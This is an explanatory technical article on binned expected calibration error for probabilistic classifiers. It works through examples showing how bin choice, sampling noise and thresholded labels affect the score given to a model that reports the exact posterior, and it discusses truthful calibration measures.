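# Why binned expected calibration error can penalise a model that reports the exact posterior when labels are thresholded

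## What does binned expected calibration error compute?

Expected calibration error (ECE) is a number between 0 and 1 that summarises how far a classifier's predicted probabilities are from the frequencies with which the predicted events happen. Lower is better. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) describes ECE as perhaps the most widely used measure of its kind in machine learning. In practice, people nearly always compute it by sorting predictions into bins. A model that reports exactly the right probability for every input can still get a bad binned score, however large the test set, if the labels were made by applying a cut-off to those probabilities.

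### Calibration, and what it leaves out

A probabilistic classifier takes an input x, such as a medical scan, and outputs a probability for each class. With two classes, 0 and 1, it only needs to output f(x), its probability that the label is 1. The ideal value of f(x) is the posterior η(x), the true probability that the label is 1 given x. Nobody knows η(x) outside simulations. In *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, Ferrer and Ramos (2024) start their account of evaluation from the fact that a test set contains labels but no true posteriors to compare the outputs with.

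Calibration is a weaker property that labels can test. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, explain it with a meteorologist who gives a 0.7 chance of rain. Whatever the weather does that day, it cannot show whether 0.7 was right. But one can collect all the days on which the forecast was 0.7 and check that it rained on about 70% of them, then do the same for every other forecast value. In symbols, with X for a random input and Y for its label, the model f is calibrated if, for every probability p that it outputs,

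P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p.

Calibration conditions on the model's output, not its input, so it is much easier to satisfy than matching the posterior. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) uses the example of a set of images that is half dogs and half cats. A model that outputs 0.5 for every image is calibrated, because half of the images given 0.5 are dogs, but it is useless for telling dogs from cats. The same is possible at any base rate (the overall share of positive labels). If 30% of patients have a disease, a model that gives every patient 0.3 is calibrated even though it uses no information about individual patients.

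A model can be calibrated even if its confidence is wrong for every input. Gupta and Ramdas imagine two equally common kinds of patient, with a model that is 60% confident in its diagnosis for both. The diagnosis is right for 20% of the first kind and all of the second. Across all patients given a confidence of 0.6, the model is right 60% of the time, which is all that calibration requires. If labels are 1 with probability η(x), a model with f(x) = η(x) everywhere is calibrated, but many calibrated models are far from η.

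### The formula, and ten predictions by hand

Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014), in *Binary Classifier Calibration*, proposed ECE as a simple statistic for two-class models, computed over ten bins. Most later work cites the same three researchers' 2015 paper, *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, which has the same definition. Given n test cases and B bins that divide the interval from 0 to 1,

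binned ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |p_b − y_b|,

where the sum runs over the bins, n_b is the number of cases whose prediction falls in bin b, p_b is the mean prediction in that bin, and y_b is the share of its labels that are 1. So the calculation goes: sort the cases into bins by predicted probability, find the two averages in each bin, take the absolute gap between them, weight it by the bin's share of the cases, and add up. Empty bins contribute nothing.

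Suppose a model makes ten predictions and the bins are the two halves of the interval, below 0.5 and from 0.5 up.

| | Lower bin | Upper bin |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| Labels, in the same order | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| Mean prediction | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Share of positive labels | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Gap | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Weight | 0.4 | 0.6 |
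| Contribution | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The binned ECE is 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) gives an equivalent formula alongside the usual one. It sums the signed differences, label minus prediction, within each bin, takes the absolute value of each sum, then adds these values across bins and divides by n. In the lower bin the labels sum to 2 and the predictions to 1.0, a difference of +1.0. In the upper bin the labels sum to 4 and the predictions to 4.8, a difference of −0.8. Adding the absolute values and dividing by ten gives 0.18 again. This form shows that differences of opposite sign offset each other within a bin but never across bins. Merging the two bins therefore lowers the score to |1.0 − 0.8| / 10 = 0.02 for the same model on the same data.

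### Choosing the bins

The two bins above have equal width. The common alternative is equal-mass bins, with boundaries placed so that each bin holds the same number of cases. For the ten predictions, that puts the five smallest in one bin and the five largest in the other. The mean predictions are then 0.32 and 0.84, the positive share is 0.6 in both bins, and the score is 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.26, although the model is unchanged. If each prediction has its own bin, the formula compares every probability with a single 0 or 1 and gives 0.42, which has little to do with calibration.

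Using only ten cases exaggerates these swings, but the choice of bins also matters in a real test set. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) point out in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that neural networks tend to be very confident, so most predictions fall into one or two equal-width bins at the top of the range, and those bins determine most of the score. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, described 15 equal-width bins as the most popular choice at the time, and found in simulations that equal-mass bins came closer on average to the true calibration error. Some applied work has adopted equal-mass bins. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a study of tissue images from several medical centres, uses 15 of them because equal-width bins can be empty at high confidence when one class is rare.

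### The picture and the top-label version

A reliability diagram plots the same two averages for each bin, with the mean prediction on the horizontal axis and the share of positive labels on the vertical. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, apart from noise. In a hypothetical example from Naeini and colleagues, events predicted at 0.5 happen 57% of the time, so the point is slightly above the diagonal and the predictions there are too low. Binned ECE is the average vertical distance of the points from the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases in each bin.

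The diagram shows the direction of the error, which the single number does not. In the ten-prediction example the points are (0.25, 0.50) and (0.80, 0.67), above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right. The predictions are too extreme at both ends, which in a two-class problem means the model is overconfident. The plain diagram does not show how many cases each point represents, and it also depends on the choice of bins. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) draws it with nine, ten and eleven bins for one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, next to a proposed replacement that does not require choosing bins.

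Most people in machine learning first met ECE through a slightly different calculation. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) studies image classifiers with up to a thousand classes, where no single label is "positive". It keeps only the highest class probability for each input, calls this the confidence, and replaces the label with 1 if the predicted class was right and 0 if it was wrong. This top-label version compares mean confidence with accuracy within each bin. If the model is calibrated, about 80 of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8 should be correct.

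*Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) works through an example with nine images of cats, dogs and toads and five equal-width bins. Three confidences (0.83, 0.85 and 0.92) fall in the top bin. Their mean is 0.87, but two of the three predictions are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20. The bin holds a third of the images, so it contributes a third of that gap, 0.067. The other occupied bins add 0.028 and 0.010, for a total of about 0.104.

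With two classes, one can compute either version. The highest class probability is the larger of f(x) and 1 − f(x), which is never below one half, so the lower bins stay empty. In the ten-prediction example, all the confidences fall in the upper bin, where their mean is 0.78 and the accuracy is 0.6. The top-label score is therefore 0.18, the same as before. The two scores agree here because the model is overconfident on both sides of one half. If it were overconfident on one side and underconfident on the other, the two errors would offset each other in the top-label version.

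The term "top-label calibration" has two meanings in this literature. Kumar and colleagues also call this top-label calibration, while Gupta and Ramdas call it confidence calibration and keep "top-label" for a stricter notion that requires calibration within each predicted class.

### What the estimate is an estimate of

Behind the binned calculation stands a quantity defined on the whole population, with no bins in it:

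E |f(X) − P(Y = 1 | f(X))|.

For each value that the model outputs, take the true frequency of positive labels among the inputs that receive that value, find the gap, and average over inputs. It is zero exactly when the model is calibrated. The trouble is that a typical model outputs a continuous range of values, so in a finite test set almost every value occurs once and offers no frequency to compare it with. Binning gets round this by pooling neighbouring predictions, and in doing so it changes the target. As the sample grows with the bins held fixed, binned ECE approaches

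Σ_b P(f(X) in bin b) × |E[Y − f(X) | f(X) in bin b]|,

the limiting error. (*Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) writes out the same expression for the top-label version.) In a finite sample the score also carries sampling error, which fades as the test set grows.

The limiting error is never larger than the population quantity, because pooling can cancel gaps of opposite sign but cannot create new ones, and it can be far smaller. Kumar and colleagues prove that for any set of bins and any continuous one-to-one model on the unit interval, there is a data distribution on which the binned error is exactly 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. In their construction, the model's predictions are too high on half of each bin and too low on the other half. They also found a milder form of this problem in practice. For a recalibrated image network tested on ImageNet, 15 bins gave a root-mean-square calibration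 error of about 0.02, and finer bins showed that the true value was at least twice that. A better estimator would not remove the problem entirely, because Chatterjee and Barber's bound for the squared version shows that no estimator can be accurate for every possible distribution, however large the sample.

So a binned ECE of zero does not establish that a model is calibrated. But if the limiting error is above zero, the model is miscalibrated with respect to the test labels, and binning is not the cause.

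### A running example with a known posterior

To ask how the score treats a model that reports the exact posterior, one needs a problem in which the posterior is known. Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, uses a convenient one. Each input is a single number x. In class 1 the inputs follow a normal distribution with mean +μ, in class 0 a normal distribution with mean −μ, both with variance s², and the two classes are equally common. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior as the density of class 1 at x divided by the sum of the two densities. The equal priors cancel, leaving

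η(x) = 1 / (1 + r(x)), where r(x) = (density of class 0 at x) / (density of class 1 at x).

The normalising constants in r(x) cancel as well, so only the exponents remain:

r(x) = exp(−[(x + μ)² − (x − μ)²] / 2s²) = exp(−4μx / 2s²) = exp(−kx), with k = 2μ/s².

Hence η(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−kx)), the logistic curve. The exponent is linear in x because the variance is shared. With different variances, the x² terms would not cancel and the exponent would be quadratic. The constant k sets how steeply the posterior rises from 0 to 1 as x passes through zero. The larger k is, the fewer inputs have a posterior near 1/2.

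The running example fixes k = 2, which corresponds, for instance, to means of ±1 and a variance of 1. Following Leznik, it draws x uniformly between −3 and 3 instead of from the two normal distributions. This is legitimate because η(x) describes the label once x is given and does not depend on how often each x occurs. Uniform inputs make the arithmetic easy, since the share of inputs in any interval is its length divided by six. That is a better argument for them than Leznik's, which is that normal inputs would bunch near ±μ and leave too few uncertain cases. Whether they would depends on μ and s, which k = 2 alone does not determine. With means of ±1 and unit variance, about 52% of normal inputs would have a posterior between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with 37% of uniform ones. (Leznik puts the uniform share at roughly 60%, but the posterior reaches 0.9 at x = ln(9)/2 ≈ 1.10, and 1.10/3 ≈ 0.37.)

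There are two ways to label an input x. A sampled label is drawn at random and is 1 with probability η(x) and 0 otherwise. A thresholded label is fully determined by x, and is 1 if η(x) is greater than a cut-off τ and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.5, every positive x gets the label 1 and every negative x gets 0.

| Input x | Exact posterior η(x) | Sampled label | Thresholded label, τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
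| −1 | 0.12 | 1 in 12% of draws | always 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.38 | 1 in 38% of draws | always 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 1 in 62% of draws | always 1 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 1 in 88% of draws | always 1 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 1 in 98% of draws | always 1 |

Sampled and thresholded labels are both zeros and ones, so the binned ECE formula works with either. By symmetry, half the labels are 1 under each scheme, so a model that always outputs 0.5 is calibrated for both. But at a given x, the probability that the label is 1 is η(x) under sampling and either 0 or 1 under thresholding.

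## What score does the exact posterior get when labels are drawn from it?

With sampled labels, a model that reports the exact posterior has a population calibration error of zero. On a finite test set its binned ECE is above zero, because chance makes the share of positive labels in each bin differ from the mean prediction. In the running example with ten bins, the expected score is about 0.03 with 500 cases and 0.01 with 5,000, and it falls further as the test set grows.

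### Why the population error is zero

Take all the inputs whose posterior equals some value p. Each of their labels is 1 with probability p, so a share p of those labels is 1 in the long run. The model outputs p for exactly these inputs, so its prediction matches the frequency. In symbols, with f(x) = η(x),

P(Y = 1 | η(X) = p) = E[η(X) | η(X) = p] = p.

The first step averages the label's probability over all inputs whose posterior is p, and the second holds because that probability is p for each of these inputs. The gap |f(X) − P(Y = 1 | f(X))| is therefore zero at every input, and so is its average. The argument does not depend on the logistic curve or the distribution of x.

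The same averaging gives Y − η(X) mean zero within any bin, so the limiting error is zero for any bins fixed in advance. In the running example, the posteriors between 0.6 and 0.7 average 0.651, and the long-run share of positive labels in that bin is also 0.651.

### Why a finite test set gives a positive score

In a bin of n_b cases, the difference between the mean prediction and the share of positive labels is the average of n_b independent terms η(x) − y. Each term has mean zero and variance η(x)(1 − η(x)), which is at most 1/4. The standard deviation of the difference is therefore at most 1/(2√n_b), which is 0.05 with 100 cases and 0.005 with 10,000, so the difference shrinks towards zero as the number of cases grows.

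These chance differences can be positive or negative, but they never offset each other across bins because the score uses their absolute values. Kumar and colleagues explain that the two averages in a bin will differ on any finite sample even when their population values are equal, so the absolute difference is positive. These differences add up to a positive score for the exact posterior.

The size of this score follows from a standard fact: a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation s has a mean absolute value of s√(2/π), about 0.80s. Write V_b for the average of η(1 − η) over the whole population, counting only inputs in bin b and taking all others as zero. The summed differences in the bin then have a variance of about nV_b. Dividing by n and adding over bins gives

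expected binned ECE ≈ √(2/π) × (Σ_b √V_b) / √n.

In the running example, the slope of η at x is 2η(1 − η) and x has density 1/6, so V_b is the change in η across the bin divided by 12. This is 0.1/12 = 0.00833 for each of the eight middle bins. It is 0.00813 for each of the two outer bins, because η runs only from 0.0025 to 0.9975 when x lies between −3 and 3. The square roots of the ten V_b values sum to 0.911, and multiplying by 0.798 gives an expected score of about 0.73/√n.

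| Test cases | Cases in the 0.6–0.7 bin | Mean absolute gap in that bin | Expected binned ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 18 | 0.088 | 0.032 |
| 5,000 | 184 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 1,841 | 0.009 | 0.003 |

Finer bins make the expected score larger. With B equal-width bins, the same calculation gives about 0.23√(B/n), so using the common 15 bins raises the expected score at n = 500 from 0.032 to 0.040. With 100 bins, the expected score is still 0.033 at n = 5,000.

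Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, prove a general bound with the same dependence on B and n. For equal-width bins, the average distance between the score and its limiting error is at most √(2B ln 2 / n), or about 1.18√(B/n). That is about five times the value in the running example, as expected for a bound that also covers other models and data. They also prove that the expected score is never below the limiting error for any model. Sampling noise therefore raises binned ECE on average, while pooling within bins lowers it, so the reported number is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the population calibration error.

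At the extreme, each prediction has a bin to itself. A case with posterior p then has a gap of 1 − p with probability p and a gap of p with probability 1 − p, which averages

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

When each bin holds one case, the expected gap between the label and the posterior is 0.18 for p = 0.9 and 0.5 for p = 0.5. The gap averages 0.166 over the running example, and a larger test set does not reduce it, because every new case gets its own bin. The score converges to zero only when each bin holds many cases.

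### Attempts to correct the bias

Meteorologists had noticed this upward bias and published a correction for the squared version of the score before Kumar and colleagues brought it to machine learning in 2019. When each bin's gap is squared, chance adds a term of order 1/n per bin and B/n in total. The corrected estimator subtracts from each squared gap an estimate of the gap's sampling variance, y_b(1 − y_b)/(n_b − 1), where y_b is the bin's share of positive labels. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with this correction, the number of cases needed to estimate the squared error to within a constant factor grows with √B instead of B.

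They found no closed formula for the absolute version and proposed a simulation. It replaces each bin's share of positives with random draws from a normal distribution centred on that share, records how much the score rises on average, and subtracts the rise from the original score. They call this a heuristic, and for an exactly calibrated model it removes only part of the score. The simulation adds noise to data that already contains noise of the same size, which multiplies the score by about √2. Subtracting the rise therefore leaves 2 − √2, or 59%, of the original. In the running example, the score would fall from 0.032 to about 0.019.

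Roelofs and colleagues measured the bias in simulations where they knew the true calibration error. In one, they took a perfectly calibrated model with the confidence distribution of an image network, drew 200 cases, scored them with 15 equal-width bins, and repeated this a million times. The scores were systematically well above zero. Across their simulations, most of which used the root-mean-square version of the score, the bias grew as the true error shrank and was worst for perfectly calibrated models. This happens because the score uses the absolute value of the gap in each bin. Chance can only raise the measured gap when the true gap is zero, but if the true gap is two standard deviations of the noise, chance lowers the measured gap about as often as it raises it, and the average overstatement is under 1%.

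The bias also affected which recalibration method the score favoured. For ten image classifiers, they compared the method with the best score, out of three, with the best method according to curves fitted to the data. The two matched for three classifiers under the standard score and for seven under their own estimator, which keeps adding equal-mass bins as long as the share of positives rises from each bin to the next. However, the meteorologists' correction had less bias than their estimator when the model was perfectly calibrated.

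A more recent estimator avoids the absolute value. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, fit a recalibration function on one part of the test set and use it only to mark each remaining prediction f(x) as too low or too high. They average y − f(x) over the cases marked too low and f(x) − y over the cases marked too high. For the exact posterior with sampled labels, the marks have no relation to the held-out labels, so the expected value is zero at any sample size. (In their experiments they report negative estimates as zero, which makes the average slightly positive again.) For other models, the expected value is at most the true calibration error.

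They tested this on 176 two-class models with simulated labels, so the true error was known. Most estimators that fit and evaluate on the same cases overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of draws, compared with 13% to 34% for the held-out versions. For the absolute error, however, ordinary binned ECE with equal-mass bins was statistically tied with their default estimator in accuracy, and older kinds of estimators ranked the two-class models better. The median true error in this benchmark was only 0.012. In the running example, chance alone produces 0.010 with 5,000 cases, so for well-calibrated models the noise can be as large as the true error.

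### When a constant beats the exact posterior

The exact posterior's positive score matters more because noise adds different amounts to different models' scores, depending on how they spread their predictions over the bins. In the running example, a model that always outputs 0.5 puts every case in one bin, and its expected score is about 0.40/√n, compared with 0.73/√n for the exact posterior. At n = 500, these scores are 0.018 and 0.032. Both models are calibrated and both scores tend to zero as n grows, but on any realistic test set the model that ignores x will usually get the lower score. A model that always outputs 0.51 is miscalibrated by 0.01, but its expected score at n = 500 is about 0.020, which is also lower than the exact posterior's.

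Researchers describe this defect as a lack of truthfulness. A calibration measure is truthful if reporting the true probabilities minimises its expected value over labels drawn from those probabilities. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) began the systematic study of this property for forecasts made one after another. In its simplest example, outcomes come in blocks of three: a fair coin flip, then a certain 0, then a certain 1. An honest forecaster says 1/2, 0 and 1, and has a calibration error unless exactly half of the coin flips give 1. A strategic forecaster gets zero calibration error by misreporting one probability in every block. It says 1/2 for the coin flip, then says 1/2 again for the certain 0 if the coin gave 1, or for the certain 1 if the coin gave 0, so exactly half of the outcomes given 1/2 are 1.

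Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, study the setting that matters for test sets, where all predictions are fixed before anyone sees the labels. Their example draws each true probability uniformly from the interval between 1/3 and 2/3. They compute the error without bins, comparing each distinct prediction with the labels of the cases that received it. The exact posteriors are almost surely all different, so each is compared with a single label and has a gap of at least 1/3. The expected gap for a case with true probability p is 2p(1 − p), which averages 13/27, or 0.48, at any sample size. A constant prediction of 0.5 puts all the cases in one group, and with 100 cases its expected error is 0.04. A constant slightly off 0.5 is miscalibrated but still has a lower expected error than the exact posterior.

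Binning reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) considers true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. With m bins, the exact posterior has an error of order √(m/n), while a constant prediction of 0.5 has an error of order 1/√n. The constant's advantage disappears only as n grows with m fixed.

Replacing all of a model's predictions with their average can never raise its binned ECE, whatever the labels are. Hartline and colleagues prove this for a wide range of calibration measures. It holds for binned ECE because the constant prediction's score is the absolute value of the summed differences between predictions and labels over the whole test set, which cannot exceed the total of the absolute sums in separate bins.

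### A measure that the true probabilities minimise

Some familiar measures are truthful, including the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between prediction and label. Its expected value is lowest when the predictions are the true probabilities. But Haghtalab and colleagues point out that such scores do not tend to zero for correct forecasts. In the running example, the exact posterior has an expected Brier score of 0.083 on any number of cases, so the score alone is not enough to determine whether a model is calibrated.

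Hartline and colleagues constructed a measure that is truthful and also tends to zero for every calibrated model, while staying above zero for every miscalibrated one. They call it the averaged two-bin calibration error, and it works as follows:

1. Pick a cut q at random between 0 and 1, and split the cases into those with predictions below q and those with predictions of q or more.
2. In each of the two groups, add up the differences between prediction and label, and square the sum.
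3. Add the two squares and divide by n².
4. Average the result over all values of q.

The average over q has an exact formula, so drawing random cuts is unnecessary. Once the predictions are sorted, the calculation takes time proportional to n.

The proof of truthfulness rests on splitting the expected error into two parts. Let r be the reported predictions, p the true probabilities and y the sampled labels, and write A(r, y) for the measure. Then

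E[A(r, y)] = A(r, p) + (1/n²) Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i).

For a fixed cut, the expected square of the sum of differences in each group is the square of the sum's mean plus its variance. The mean is Σ(r_i − p_i), and these means produce the term A(r, p). Because the labels are independent, the variance is Σp_i(1 − p_i) over the group. Adding the two groups gives the same total variance however the cut divides the cases, so the second term does not depend on the reports. The first term, A(r, p), is never negative and is zero when r = p.

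In ordinary binned scores, the label variances do not simply add up across bins. With absolute gaps, the noise is roughly a sum of square roots of variances, and √a + √b is larger than √(a + b), so merging two bins lowers it. Squaring the gaps does not fix this if each bin is still weighted in the usual way. Each occupied bin then adds its average label variance divided by n, so a model can lower its score by occupying fewer bins. Hartline and colleagues avoid this by dropping the division by bin size. With equal-mass bins, that division is the same for every bin, so the squared score is truthful there too.

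In the running example, the exact posterior has an expected averaged two-bin error of 0.083/n. The constant 0.5 always falls on one side of the cut, so its error is the squared difference between 0.5 and the overall share of positives, which has an expected value of 0.25/n. The exact posterior's error is about a third of the constant's, whereas its binned ECE was nearly twice the constant's.

Lu and colleagues extended the construction to many classes and showed that it works with any binning rule that does not use the labels. The top-label version needs a correction because a model's report also determines which class counts as its prediction, and choosing a different class can reduce the noise. The correction adds the model's error rate divided by n, which restores truthfulness and vanishes on large samples. In an experiment with one small image network saved at many points in training,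 the usual top-label score reversed its relationship with predictive quality when the number of bins rose from 5 to 2,000, but the truthful scores did not. All of these guarantees assume that labels are drawn from the true probabilities, so they do not apply to thresholded labels.

### Does a correct forecast of 0.51 cost 0.51?

Leznik argues that sampled labels already make binned ECE prefer overconfident models, for a reason unrelated to how predictions spread over bins. Suppose the posterior for an input is 0.51. The label is 0 or 1 with nearly equal probability, so according to the paper, a model that outputs 0.51 has an error of about |0.51 − y|, or close to 0.51 on average. A model that outputs 0.99 has a large error only when the label is 0, so it does better in expectation.

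The arithmetic is nearly right for a single label. The average of |0.51 − y| is 2 × 0.51 × 0.49 = 0.500. For a forecast of 0.99 it is 0.51 × 0.01 + 0.49 × 0.99 = 0.490, so the overconfident forecast does score better, by about 0.01. But this applies only when each bin holds one prediction. The result is very different when a bin holds many, because binned ECE averages the labels in a bin before taking the absolute value.

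| True probability | Forecast | Mean gap to a single label | Expected binned ECE on 10,000 such cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.500 | 0.004 |
| 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.490 | 0.480 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.420 | 0.004 |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.320 | 0.250 |

The order also reverses with only two cases in the bin instead of 10,000. The expected gap is then 0.255 for the forecast of 0.51 and 0.485 for the forecast of 0.99. The last two rows use the numbers from the paper's opening example, a radiologist who is 70% confident that a tumour is malignant. The same mistake affects the paper's claim there that a model reporting 0.95 would get a smaller penalty than one reporting 0.70.

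The argument also conflicts with the paper's introduction, where Leznik correctly states that for sampled labels the error of the exact posterior tends to zero as the sample grows. Leznik later says that the gap between a probability and its binary realisation is structural and does not shrink with more data. This would require P(Y = 1 | η(X) = p) to differ from p.

The introduction also makes a weaker claim, that the noise in sampled labels is enough to make the score misrank models systematically. The comparison with a constant shows that misranking can happen, but the effect favours models whose predictions fall in fewer bins, and it is small compared with the effect of serious overconfidence. In the running example, a model that triples the slope of the logistic curve (outputting 1/(1 + exp(−6x))) has a limiting error of 0.077 on sampled labels, more than twice the expected error of the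 exact posterior from noise at n = 500. Leznik finds a persistent error for the exact posterior, about 0.115 at every sample size, in experiments that use thresholded labels.

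## Why does the error persist when labels are thresholds of the posterior?

In the running example, the inputs whose posterior lies between 0.6 and 0.7 have a mean posterior of 0.651. With sampled labels, the share of positives among them approaches 0.651 as the test set grows. With a cut-off of 0.5, all of them are positive, so the gap between the share of positives and the mean posterior is 0.349. A larger test set does not shrink this gap, because every input it adds in this range also has the label 1.

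In symbols, sampling gave P(Y = 1 | η(X) = p) = p. Thresholding makes this probability 0 if p is at most τ and 1 if p is greater. The exact posterior is therefore miscalibrated with respect to these labels wherever it is not already 0 or 1. Writing 1[η > τ] for the thresholded label, its population calibration error is

E |η(X) − 1[η(X) > τ]|.

How much of this error the binned score picks up depends on where the bin edges lie.

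### Bins on one side of the cut-off

In a bin wholly below τ, every label is 0, so the gap is the mean of η over the bin. In a bin wholly above τ, every label is 1, so the gap is the mean of 1 − η. In both cases, the differences between label and prediction have the same sign throughout the bin, so they don't cancel, and the gap equals the average absolute difference.

If τ is a bin edge, every bin is of this kind. Weighting the gaps by the bins' shares of the inputs and adding them up gives

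limiting error = E |η − 1[η > τ]|,

which is the whole population error. (Inputs with a posterior of exactly τ could spoil this, but in the running example only x = 0 has one, and it has probability zero.) Berta and colleagues prove a more general fact about the absolute version of the error: an estimate is exact as soon as it correctly identifies, for each prediction, whether the prediction is too high or too low. With an edge at τ, the bins always identify this correctly.

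For the running example with τ = 0.5, symmetry allows averaging 1 − η over positive x only:

(1/3) ∫₀³ dx / (1 + exp(2x)) = (ln 2 − ln(1 + e⁻⁶)) / 6 = 0.1151.

A bin below the cut-off that covers posteriors from a to b contributes ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))/12 to the error. The logistic curve has slope p(1 − p), so a small interval dp of posteriors holds a share dp/(12p(1 − p)) of the inputs. Multiplying this share by the gap p and integrating from a to b gives the contribution. In the lowest bin, a is 0.0025, the smallest posterior in the example.

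| Posterior | Share of inputs | Mean posterior = gap | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | 31.7% | 0.027 | 0.0086 |
| 0.1–0.2 | 6.8% | 0.145 | 0.0098 |
| 0.2–0.3 | 4.5% | 0.248 | 0.0111 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 3.7% | 0.349 | 0.0128 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 3.4% | 0.450 | 0.0152 |

The unrounded contributions of the five lower bins add up to 0.0576. The five upper bins mirror them, which brings the total to 0.1151. The two outermost bins hold 63% of the inputs but contribute only 15% of the error, so most of the error comes from the other 37% of inputs.

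### The same value at every sample size

Leznik's fourth experiment tests whether the error is sampling noise. If it were, the mean error would fall towards zero as the test set grew. The experiment uses the running example with ten bins and a cut-off of 0.5, and repeats the calculation 500 times at each of five sample sizes.

The theory predicts the spread of the results as well as their mean. With τ on a bin edge, the score on any test set is

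(1/n) Σ_i |η(x_i) − y_i|,

a plain average of n independent terms. Each term has mean 0.1151 and standard deviation 0.1376, so the score has mean 0.1151 and standard deviation 0.1376/√n.

| Test cases | Mean score (Leznik) | Standard deviation (Leznik) | Predicted standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.1152 | 0.0062 | 0.0062 |
| 1,000 | 0.1152 | 0.0044 | 0.0044 |
| 2,000 | 0.1149 | 0.0031 | 0.0031 |
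| 5,000 | 0.1151 | 0.0020 | 0.0019 |
| 10,000 | 0.1151 | 0.0013 | 0.0014 |

The agreement is as close as 500 repetitions allow. Leznik describes the value 0.115 as approximately E|η − 1[η > τ]|. With ten bins and this cut-off, the equality is exact, and the expected score has this value even for a test set of one case. The upward bias that affects sampled labels is absent because all the labels in a bin are the same, so chance cannot change the sign of the bin's gap. The score varies only with which inputs enter the test set.

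A theorem by Hanada and Futami implies that, for any model and any ten bins fixed in advance, the score on error-free labels is within √(21.2/n) of the limiting error with probability 95%. At n = 10,000 this bound is 0.046, which is many times the actual spread but small enough to keep the score above 0.069.

### The bin that contains the cut-off

A bin that contains τ has labels of both kinds. Predictions below τ are higher than their labels and predictions above τ are lower, so these differences offset each other. Nixon and colleagues warned that such cancellation makes it hard to tell whether one model's lower score reflects better calibration.

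The documentation for scikit-learn's *calibration_curve*, which computes the points of a reliability diagram, has an example with nine predictions between 0.1 and 1, grouped into three equal-width bins. The four predictions below 0.5 have the label 0 and the five above it have the label 1, as they would if the predictions were exact posteriors and the labels were thresholded at 0.5.

| | Lower bin | Middle bin | Upper bin |
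|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.1 to 0.3 in steps of 0.1 | 0.4 and 0.65 | 0.7 to 1 in steps of 0.1 |
| Mean prediction | 0.2 | 0.525 | 0.85 |
| Share of positive labels | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gap | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.15 |

The two predictions in the middle bin are the furthest from their labels, by 0.4 and 0.35, yet their bin has by far the smallest gap. The binned ECE is 0.139, but it would be 0.217 with two bins split at 0.5.

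The loss has a simple formula. Let A be the average of η over the whole population, counting only inputs in the bin that lie at or below τ and taking all others as zero. Let C be the same kind of average of 1 − η for the inputs in the bin above τ. Without cancellation the bin would contribute A + C. It actually contributes |A − C|, which is smaller by twice the lesser of the two. All other bins lie on one side of τ and lose nothing, so

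limiting error = E |η − 1[η > τ]| − 2 min(A, C).

In the running example with τ = 0.5, any even number of equal-width bins has an edge at the cut-off and gives a limit of 0.1151. An odd number places 0.5 at the centre of the middle bin, where A = C by symmetry, so that bin contributes nothing. With B bins, for odd B greater than one, this lowers the limit by ln(1 + 1/B)/6.

| Equal-width bins | Bin containing 0.5 | Share of inputs in it | Loss | Limiting error |
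|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–1 | 100% | 0.1151 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.333–0.667 | 11.6% | 0.0479 | 0.0672 |
| 5 | 0.4–0.6 | 6.8% | 0.0304 | 0.0847 |
| 10 | none | – | 0 | 0.1151 |
| 15 | 0.467–0.533 | 2.2% | 0.0108 | 0.1044 |
| 101 | 0.495–0.505 | 0.3% | 0.0016 | 0.1135 |

The error can drop from ten bins to fifteen, as it does here, because fifteen bins are not a subdivision of ten. The edges move, and 0.5 goes from an edge to the middle of a bin. Kumar and colleagues prove that splitting existing bins can never lower the limiting error. The table's results are consistent with this. Going from five bins to ten splits each bin in two, going from five to fifteen splits each in three, and both raise the error.

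Software packages differ in their default number of bins. scikit-learn uses five equal-width bins, the library from efs-opensource uses ten, and the function described in Lightning AI's *Calibration Error* uses fifteen. On a large test set from the running example, these three settings would give binary scores of 0.085, 0.115 and 0.104 for the same model and labels.

Equal-mass bins can lose more of the error than equal-width bins. With fifteen equal-mass bins, the middle bin holds 6.7% of the inputs, three times as many as with fifteen equal-width bins, and the limiting error falls to 0.0851. With an even number of equal-mass bins, one bin edge is at the median posterior, which is 0.5 here, so no error is lost in the limit.

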